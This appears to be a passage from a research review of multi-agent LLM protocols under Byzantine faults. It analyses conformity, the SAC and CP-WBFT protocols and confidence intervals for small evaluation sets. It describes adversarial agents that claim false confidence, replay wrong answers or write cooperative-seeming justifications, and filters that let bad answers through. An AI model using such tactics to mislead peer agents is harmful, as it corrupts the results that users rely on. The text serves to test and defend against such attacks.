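An agent that is willing to learn from its peers depends on what they believe. Hao and colleagues measured this with 250 GPT-4o agents that had given a wrong answer and repeated it when asked again. Each agent then saw four peers' answers without the reasoning behind them. The researchers wrote these answers using the answer key, to vary the number of correct peers while keeping the question and the agent's first answer the same.

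| Correct peers out of four | Agents that then answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

Accuracy rose by 8.4 points when one peer was correct rather than none. This is the best evidence that an agent can recognise a right answer on its merits, because three peers backed the same wrong answer in both cases. Accuracy rose by another 47.2 points when a second peer was correct, but the wrong answer also lost its majority. The agents seem to have responded much more to the number of peers backing an answer than to its quality.

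All 250 agents began with wrong answers, so this experiment measures correction (wrong to right) but not spoiling (right to wrong). The researchers recorded both in the ordinary exchange. The next table covers agents that had kept their answer when asked again alone, and it includes those that started wrong only if at least one peer was right. Each cell gives the rate when peers sent only answers, then the rate when they also sent their reasoning.

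| Peers who shared the agent's first answer | Right agents that adopted a wrong answer | Wrong agents that adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% / 95.9% | 60.1% / 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% / 61.3% | 47.9% / 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% / 24.9% | 34.0% / 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% / 6.5% | 18.9% / 14.8% |

With the same number of supporters, wrong agents usually moved to the right answer more readily than right agents moved to a wrong one. This is some evidence that exchange helps and that models can tell good messages from bad. The exception is the top row, where 94 of the 98 agents that were alone in being right gave up their answer after reading the others' reasoning. A strong agent surrounded by weak ones will often be in that position on hard questions.

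Exchange can also fail to help when no peer has the right answer. Of the 1,811 wrong agents in this sample, 49.2% had no correct peer, and only 11.3% had a correct majority among their peers.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, observed the same pressure in logic puzzles. The agents debated one character at a time, trying to work out whether that character always told the truth, always lied or might do either. With every model, agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer at least 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, the strongest model reached the right answer in 34.4% of cases and the weakest in 3.6%.

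Yet in this study, the agents' average accuracy rose after debate from 35.3% to 77.1% on puzzles with four characters and from 22.7% to 44.9% on puzzles with eight. Some of this improvement may come from working through the puzzle again, since Wu and colleagues did not test agents that reconsidered without peers. But the result shows that conformity does not necessarily make the gain negative. Deferring to the majority raises accuracy when the majority is right often enough. Similarly, *From Debate to Decision* found that debate followed by a vote was more accurate than the alternatives it tested, including a vote without debate, even though nearly a quarter of its disputed questions ended in unanimous error.

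### Errors in an agent's own scoring

SAC protects agents from false confidence by having each of them score its neighbours' answers itself. This makes the receiver's scoring the weak point. If a strong agent scores a wrong answer highly, the filter keeps that answer, and the next prompt includes it as a recommended answer.

The results after each round suggest that such errors, or errors in the rewriting that follows, can lower the agents' accuracy. The table covers the 30 Commonsense170k questions in the complete network. The last column assumes that the adversary never answered correctly.

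| After round | Strong | Weak | Gain over all seven agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 83.3% | 75.0% | |
| 1 | 66.7% | 83.3% | −7.1 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 73.3% | −2.4 |
| 3 | 73.3% | 83.3% | −3.3 |
| 4 | 76.7% | 80.0% | −2.4 |
| 5 | 70.0% | 76.7% | −7.1 |
| 6 | 83.3% | 80.0% | +1.4 |

Stopping the run after five rounds would have given a gain of about −7 and left the strong agents 13 points below their standalone accuracy. After six rounds, they were back at their starting accuracy. Lee and colleagues report a final gain of 0.0 because their summary table lists the strong agents at 82%, slightly below the figure in their round-by-round table.

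Strong agents were less accurate after rounds 1, 3 and 5 than after rounds 2, 4 and 6, so the recovery in round 6 was part of an alternation rather than the end of a steady improvement. The alternation appears in all three networks, both on these questions and on the full RTE set, which was run with other models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of 30 questions. In the complete network on RTE, the strong agents started at 79.4% and then scored 69.9%, 77.4%, 69.9%, 78.1%, 68.7% and 79.4%. Every published run used six rounds, so the runs on both sets ended on one of the more accurate, even-numbered rounds. The strong agents' accuracy does not alternate regularly on MATH or MATH-500.

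Simultaneous updating could produce this pattern. If one agent answers 12 and another answers 18, and each adopts the other's answer at the same time, they swap answers and may swap back in the next round. In the first three rounds on Commonsense170k, the weak agents were most accurate when the strong ones were least accurate, which is consistent with swapping. On RTE, the weak agents' accuracy did not mirror that of the strong ones, so swapping is at most part of the explanation.

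The table does not distinguish bad scores from bad revisions. An agent may score every answer sensibly and still rewrite its own answer for the worse, and some agents change their answers merely because they see a question again. But there are independent reasons to expect scoring errors. In the study by Laddha and colleagues, the most accurate small judge was wrong about 10% of the time even though it could see the reference answer, which SAC's agents cannot. With very short replies, 60–65% of the three best judges' errors consisted of accepting a wrong solution, which is the dangerous kind of error for a filter because it lets bad answers through.

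How much a model can reason before it replies also affects its accuracy. Qwen3-4B, the strong model in several SAC experiments, judged 71.4% of WinoGrande solutions correctly when it had to reply within ten tokens and 94.6% when it could reason first. On a set of school maths problems, the longer replies lowered its accuracy from 97.7% to 91.6%. SAC asks for a single number as the score, so it may work better for maths than for questions about everyday situations, at least with models that don't reason privately before they reply.

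A badly calibrated agent can also fail to improve. Lee and colleagues describe an overconfident weak agent that gives its neighbours' correct answers low scores, discards them and stays wrong. This doesn't turn any correct answers into wrong ones, but it leaves no corrections to offset the strong agents' losses.

### Finding the cause of a loss

The most informative single test is to run the same network without adversaries. If the loss disappears, the protocol fails only under attack; if it remains, the honest agents are lowering one another's accuracy. Lee and colleagues had at least one adversary in every network, so we can't tell from their results how much of SAC's small losses an attacker caused. The honest agents probably caused more, since the adversary's answers to unrelated questions should be easy to reject, but this is untested.

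Reporting accuracy separately for strong and weak agents after every round then helps narrow down the cause. A drop in round 1 that never reverses suggests copying, as under CP-WBFT, while swings from round to round suggest unstable revision. Also reporting the average of the last two rounds keeps the result from depending on whether the number of rounds is even or odd.

Researchers can use counts of corrected and spoiled answers to tell whether a protocol needs to protect right answers better or spread them better. If accuracy falls below the standalone level and both counts are high, the protocol needs a better way to tell good messages from bad. If both counts are low, most messages have no effect, and a stricter filter would achieve little. To diagnose the loss further, researchers can change one element of the run at a time.

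| Suspected cause | Change to make | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| False confidence | Keep the adversary's answers but lower the confidence it claims | The loss shrinks, mostly among its direct neighbours |
| Weak neighbours | Replace the weak agents with copies of the strong one | The strong agents keep more of their right answers |
| Persuasive reasoning | Send answers without explanations | Agents spoil fewer answers |
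| Wrong majorities | Sort spoiled answers by how many peers shared them | Most come from agents with little or no support |
| Scoring errors | Replace the agents' scores with scores from the answer key | The loss shrinks although the messages are the same |
| Unstable answers | Have agents answer again without peers | A similar loss appears without any exchange |

More than one of these changes may reduce the same loss. The only strong agent in a group faces weak neighbours, a wrong majority and perhaps a persuasive false argument at once, so the effects of the separate changes may not add up to the total loss.

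### When a small loss is acceptable

An agent that can work alone has no reason, on accuracy grounds, to join an exchange that makes it less accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unprotected exchange adds 3 points to standalone accuracy when everyone is honest and loses 40 under attack, while a filtered exchange lowers accuracy by 1 point in either case. If a share p of questions comes under attack, the unprotected exchange has an expected gain of 3 − 43p, so the filter is better than no filter once p exceeds 4/43, or 9.3%. Disconnecting has a gain of zero, which is better than the filtered exchange at any p and better than the unprotected one once p exceeds 7.0%.

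Some agents can't be disconnected. Those that control copies of one database, for example, have to settle on the same answer, and agreement that survives an attack may justify losing a point of accuracy. The protocol should then be compared with other protocols under the same attack. If the agents on HMMT-25 had to communicate, SAC's eight spoiled answers are easy to accept beside the 108 under CP-WBFT. But if each agent holds only some of the facts, even a small negative gain is a bad sign, because pooling the facts should have raised accuracy well above that of any agent alone.

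The loss also has to be small for each agent whose answer somebody relies on. An average loss of one point across four agents can mean that one agent lost four points and the others lost nothing. The loss has to be small at every round where the run might stop, too. On Commonsense170k, ending the SAC run one round early to save money would have left the strong agents with 70% accuracy instead of 83%.

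## Which faults were tested, and how much the samples can show

A Byzantine agent can in theory do anything, but an experiment tests only the behaviour the researchers set up, and the protocol's score applies only to that behaviour. The main experiments with language-model agents cover a narrow range of behaviours, and several use only ten or thirty questions.

### What the faulty agents did

| Experiment | Faulty agents | What they do | Same message to every neighbour |
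|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 6 of 7, or 14 of 15 | Try to answer correctly, using a weaker model | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | 1 to 3 adversaries of 7, plus up to 2 weak agents | The adversaries send a stored answer to another question, with a false confidence of 1.0 under CP-WBFT | Yes |
| Berdoz and colleagues | 1 to 4, beside 8 honest agents | Choose numbers and justifications freely to prevent agreement | Yes, by rule |
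| Anand and Pappas | Varies, beside 15 honest agents | Push the others towards the top or bottom of the range | Yes |

Zheng and colleagues' faulty agents are the least like classical traitors. The paper's appendix lists "attack strategies", but these only determine where the weaker agents are placed, such as at the root of a tree or the end of a chain. The published prompts tell the agents to be helpful assistants, and none tells them to mislead.

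Lee and colleagues define an adversary broadly enough to include an agent that sends inconsistent information to different neighbours. The adversary they tested only broadcasts one stored answer, without reacting to what the others send or offering an argument. They list testing only this behaviour as a limitation.

The adversaries in Berdoz and colleagues' number game can do more, because they read the game's history, adapt to it and write justifications that make them look cooperative. But the rules prevent them from sending different messages to different agents, forging an identity or blocking anyone else's messages. Berdoz and colleagues call this a restricted Byzantine model and note that they tried only one adversarial strategy. Anand and Pappas did not tell their adversaries that the honest agents were trimming extreme numbers.

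In all four experiments, each faulty agent sends the same message to all its neighbours, so none of the experiments tests the central fault in the generals' problem, where a traitor tells one colleague "attack" and another "retreat".

### How often the "Byzantine" agents were right

Zheng and colleagues call their main experiment an extreme test with a fault rate of 85.7%, because six of the seven agents are "Byzantine". In the runs where agents stated their own confidence, many of these six gave right answers before any exchange.

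In the complete network, initial accuracy on the ten maths problems was 70%, or 49 right replies out of 70. The one honest agent gave at most ten right replies, so the other six gave at least 39 out of 60, or 65%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 52% for the network with the lowest initial accuracy, and 67% for the random network in the larger experiment, where fourteen of the fifteen agents were "Byzantine".

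The number of wrong replies is a better guide to how severe the test was. The complete network began with 21 wrong replies on ten problems, an average of 2.1 wrong agents per problem. Classical theory allows at most two faulty members in a group of seven. The average was only slightly above this limit, although the mistakes may have been concentrated on a few hard problems.

The safety questions were harder for the weaker agents, which may have answered as few as 13% correctly in the complete network. In the runs that read confidence from inside the model, six of the seven agents were probably wrong on every question, because the researchers had selected questions that separated the two models. Most agents in those runs were wrong, but they did not falsify their confidence. In the published example, each of the six wrong agents had a confidence of 0.005, a number that an adversary would have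 no reason to give the protocol.

### Success with more than a third of agents faulty

Zheng and colleagues write that groups of language-model agents often tolerate more faulty members than the classical limit of fewer than one third. Their results do not contradict the theorem behind that limit, because the theorem concerns the worst possible adversary, and a group that survives one kind of faulty behaviour may still fail under another.

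Suppose one of three generals is a traitor. The two loyal generals both start with "attack", and the traitor sends "retreat" to both. Each loyal general then holds two votes for "attack" and one for "retreat", so a simple majority vote brings both to the right decision. The group succeeds even though one third of its generals are traitors, because this traitor's behavior is easy to handle. The proof that three generals can't tolerate a traitor depends on a traitor who sends different messages to the two loyal generals.

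Anand and Pappas give the same explanation for their own results, in which trimming kept working with more adversaries than the bound allows.

The rule that every agent sends the same message to everyone also changes the theoretical limit. In a complete network with reliable delivery, all honest agents then hold identical lists of answers. They can agree by applying the same fixed rule to the list, such as taking the most common answer and breaking ties in favour of the lowest number. If all honest agents start with the same answer, that answer wins as long as they are a majority, which requires only

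n ≥ 2f + 1.

Seven agents can therefore tolerate three such adversaries instead of two. Lee and colleagues' runs with four strong agents and three adversaries meet this weaker condition but not the classical one, which would require ten agents. In the complete network, a simple vote can also succeed in these runs when the strong agents agree, so a protocol's success there doesn't show that it can do more than a vote.

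The claim of Zheng and colleagues still rests on a sound idea, that language models can check a message by working out the answer themselves. If all honest agents can solve a problem alone, they can ignore everyone else and still agree, however many adversaries there are. Such agents can do better than the bound suggests because they use information that the theorem assumes they lack. The claim then depends on how reliably the honest agents can solve or check the problem, and the number of faulty agents alone is a poor measure of how hard the test was.

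### CP-WBFT without self-reported confidence

If the adversary does its damage by claiming a confidence of 1.0, the system might avoid the losses that Lee and colleagues found for CP-WBFT by measuring each agent's confidence instead of asking for it. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) tested this by calculating confidence from the probabilities that each model assigned to its own output. Its groups had three honest agents and one hostile one, exactly the proportion that the classical bound allows.

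Without an adversary, the modified protocol helped groups agree in a number game. Against the strongest adversary in the study, it barely affected agreement in that game. In debates, it recovered only about a sixth of the accuracy the honest agents had lost, while a version of SAC recovered about a quarter. False claims of confidence are therefore only part of the problem, and the stored answers used by Lee and colleagues were a mild test for SAC too.

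The study does not establish how the original CP-WBFT would perform, because Ju and colleagues tested a modified version. They used confidence to decide which messages an agent could read, whereas agents in the original protocol adopt a more confident neighbour's answer. They also left out the protocol's final selection step.

### What ten or thirty questions can show

A group's score on ten questions estimates how it would do on many similar questions. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for that underlying score, calculated by a method whose ranges contain it in 95% of repeated samples.

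The textbook method fails when a score is 0% or 100%, because it then gives an interval of zero width, as if ten right answers proved perfection. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared several methods on simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for a share p of n questions is

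[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

When every answer is right, the lower limit simplifies to n / (n + 3.84), so ten right answers out of ten give a lower limit of 72%. When every answer is wrong, the upper limit is 3.84 / (n + 3.84), so no right answers out of thirty give an upper limit of 11%.

| Result | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| CP-WBFT, hidden-level probe, RA | 10 of 10 | 72–100% |
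| CP-WBFT, prompt-level probe, maths, complete network, RA | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| CP-WBFT, prompt-level probe, safety, complete network, RA | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| CP-WBFT, AIME 2025, H-Majority | 0 of 30 | 0–11% |
| SAC, AIME 2025, complete network, H-Majority | 23 of 30 | 59–88% |
| CP-WBFT, MATH, MERG, H-Majority | 38 of 100 | 29–48% |
| SAC, MATH, MERG, H-Majority | 79 of 100 | 70–86% |
| Number game, 2 adversaries, temperature 0.5, no trimming | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
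| The same game with trimming | 10 of 10 | 72–100% |

SAC's advantage over CP-WBFT is far too large to be due to which questions happened to be chosen, and so is the effect of trimming in this row of the number game. But ten questions are too few to distinguish an RA of 90% from one of 100%, so Zheng and colleagues' maths results do not establish which networks produce the best group answers.

The collapse of CP-WBFT on AIME 2025 is also clear for individual agents. Before the exchange, their average accuracy was 61.9%, with a lower limit of 44% even if the seven agents' answers to a problem count as only one observation. After the exchange, no agent in the complete network was right on any of the 30 problems. Average accuracy can't be higher than the share of problems with at least one right agent, so the upper limit of 11% for that share also applies to average accuracy.

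Berdoz et al. publish Wilson intervals with their main results, as do Anand and Pappas. Both teams count each run of the game as one observation, which is appropriate because each run starts from newly drawn numbers. The accuracy tables in Zheng et al. and Lee et al. give no intervals.

### Why seven agents are not seven observations

In the hidden-level runs on the complete network, seven agents answered ten questions, and all 70 final replies were right. The sample is effectively ten, because six agents copied the seventh's answer to each question, so their replies added no information about how often that answer is right. A Wilson interval for ten of ten starts at 72%, while one for 70 of 70 starts at 95%.

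Replies to the same question are related even before any exchange, since an easy question is easy for most agents and a misleading one may mislead them all. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that pooling several answers to each question violates the assumption of independence behind the usual formula. If K agents' answers have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

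K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

independent answers. *PACE* (2026), a study of coordination and voting among agents, uses this expression for the votes in a debate. Seven agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 7 / 4 = 1.75 independent agents, and seven identical ones are worth one.

Communication usually makes agents' replies more correlated. In the long debates in *Who Convinced Whom?*, three agents became equivalent to roughly one independent voter, while agents that reconsidered alone stayed more independent. An interval that treats replies as independent can therefore be more misleading after agents communicate than before.

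Repeated rounds cause the same problem. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) found much wider intervals when it treated all the rounds of a task as one group. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of models playing games, also found that allowing for related trials made the intervals for individual models a median of 4.1 times wider.

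Adding agents also reduces uncertainty less than adding questions does. In Miller's example, question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Seven independent attempts at each question would reduce the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, by about 35% compared with one attempt. Using seven times as many questions would reduce it by 62%. Even unlimited attempts would not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

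### Whether a gain of +0.4 is real

A researcher can test a gain by calculating the change in the agents' average accuracy on each question and treating these changes as the observations. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the changes divided by the square root of the number of questions. Using changes also removes variation in question difficulty, which affects the scores before and after in the same way.

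On 100 MATH problems in the complete network, SAC gained 0.4 points. The weak agents gained 16 right replies and the strong agents lost 13, a net gain of three out of 700. Lee and colleagues do not publish the changes by question, but no arrangement of them could make this average clearly different from zero. Even in the most favourable case, where three questions gain one right reply each and the totals for the other 97 stay the same, the usual 95% interval runs from −0.05 to +0.91 points.

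The true uncertainty is probably larger. At least 29 replies must have changed between right and wrong. If each change was on a different question, the interval would run from −1.1 to +1.9, and it would take about 1,250 questions to distinguish a gain of this size from zero.

SAC's gain of 6.4 points on MATH-500 in the complete network is more convincing because both the gain and the sample are larger. With 500 questions, the gain is distinguishable from zero unless the standard deviation of the per-question changes was above 73 points, which would require most questions to flip between nearly all right and nearly all wrong.

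The strong agents lost 3.25 points on the 100 MATH problems. Whether chance could explain the loss depends on how many questions lost or gained right replies, and those counts are unpublished. If 13 questions lost one right reply each and none gained any, the interval would run from −4.9 to −1.6, and the loss would be clear. If 33 questions lost one each and 20 gained one each, the interval would run from −6.8 to +0.3, and chance could explain the loss.

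The ten-question experiments are even noisier. In the prompt-level maths runs by Zheng and colleagues, initial accuracy differed between networks by up to 11.43 points, as much as the chain network gained from the exchange. The star network with a weak agent in the centre gained 1.43 points, equivalent to a single reply.

### Resampling by question

Formulas become awkward for measures such as H-Majority, where one changed reply can decide a vote or have no effect. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data, works for any of the five measures. For a network of agents, each draw has to take whole questions:

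1. Record every agent's answer to every question, before the exchange and after each round.
2. Draw as many questions as the original set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. For each question drawn, keep all the agents' answers from all the rounds together.
4. Recalculate the gain, RA, H-Majority or any other measure on this new set.
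5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

To compare two protocols, researchers should use the same draw of questions for both and record the difference each time. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) did this 100,000 times for debates on 1,000 questions, comparing agents whose relations were all positive with agents whose relations were all negative. Positive relations raised the share of initial disagreements that ended in consensus by 43.1 points (interval 37.8 to 48.2). They also lowered the share of those consensuses that were right by 8.5 points (interval 1.0 to 15.8). The second interval excludes zero, so the drop is real by this test, but the interval is wide and the size of the drop is uncertain.

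Resampling doesn't solve the problem of a very small question set. In the simulations of Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals were also too narrow when there were few questions. The hidden-level results of Zheng and colleagues are an extreme example. If each of the ten questions began with one right agent and ended with seven, every resample would give a gain of exactly +85.71, and the interval would have no width. The Wilson interval of 72–100% for the share of questions on which all seven agents end up right better reflects the uncertainty that comes from having only ten questions.

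Either kind of interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling questions. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how models respond to a single scenario, gives a similar warning that its Wilson intervals describe variation within that scenario and do not extend to others. Results for a network under attack also vary with the adversary's behaviour, its position and the choice of models. A thousand more AIME problems would narrow the interval for CP-WBFT against an adversary that replays stored answers, but would provide no information about a different adversary. To estimate this variation across attacks, researchers have to run several adversaries and positions on the same questions and report the worst result as well as the average.
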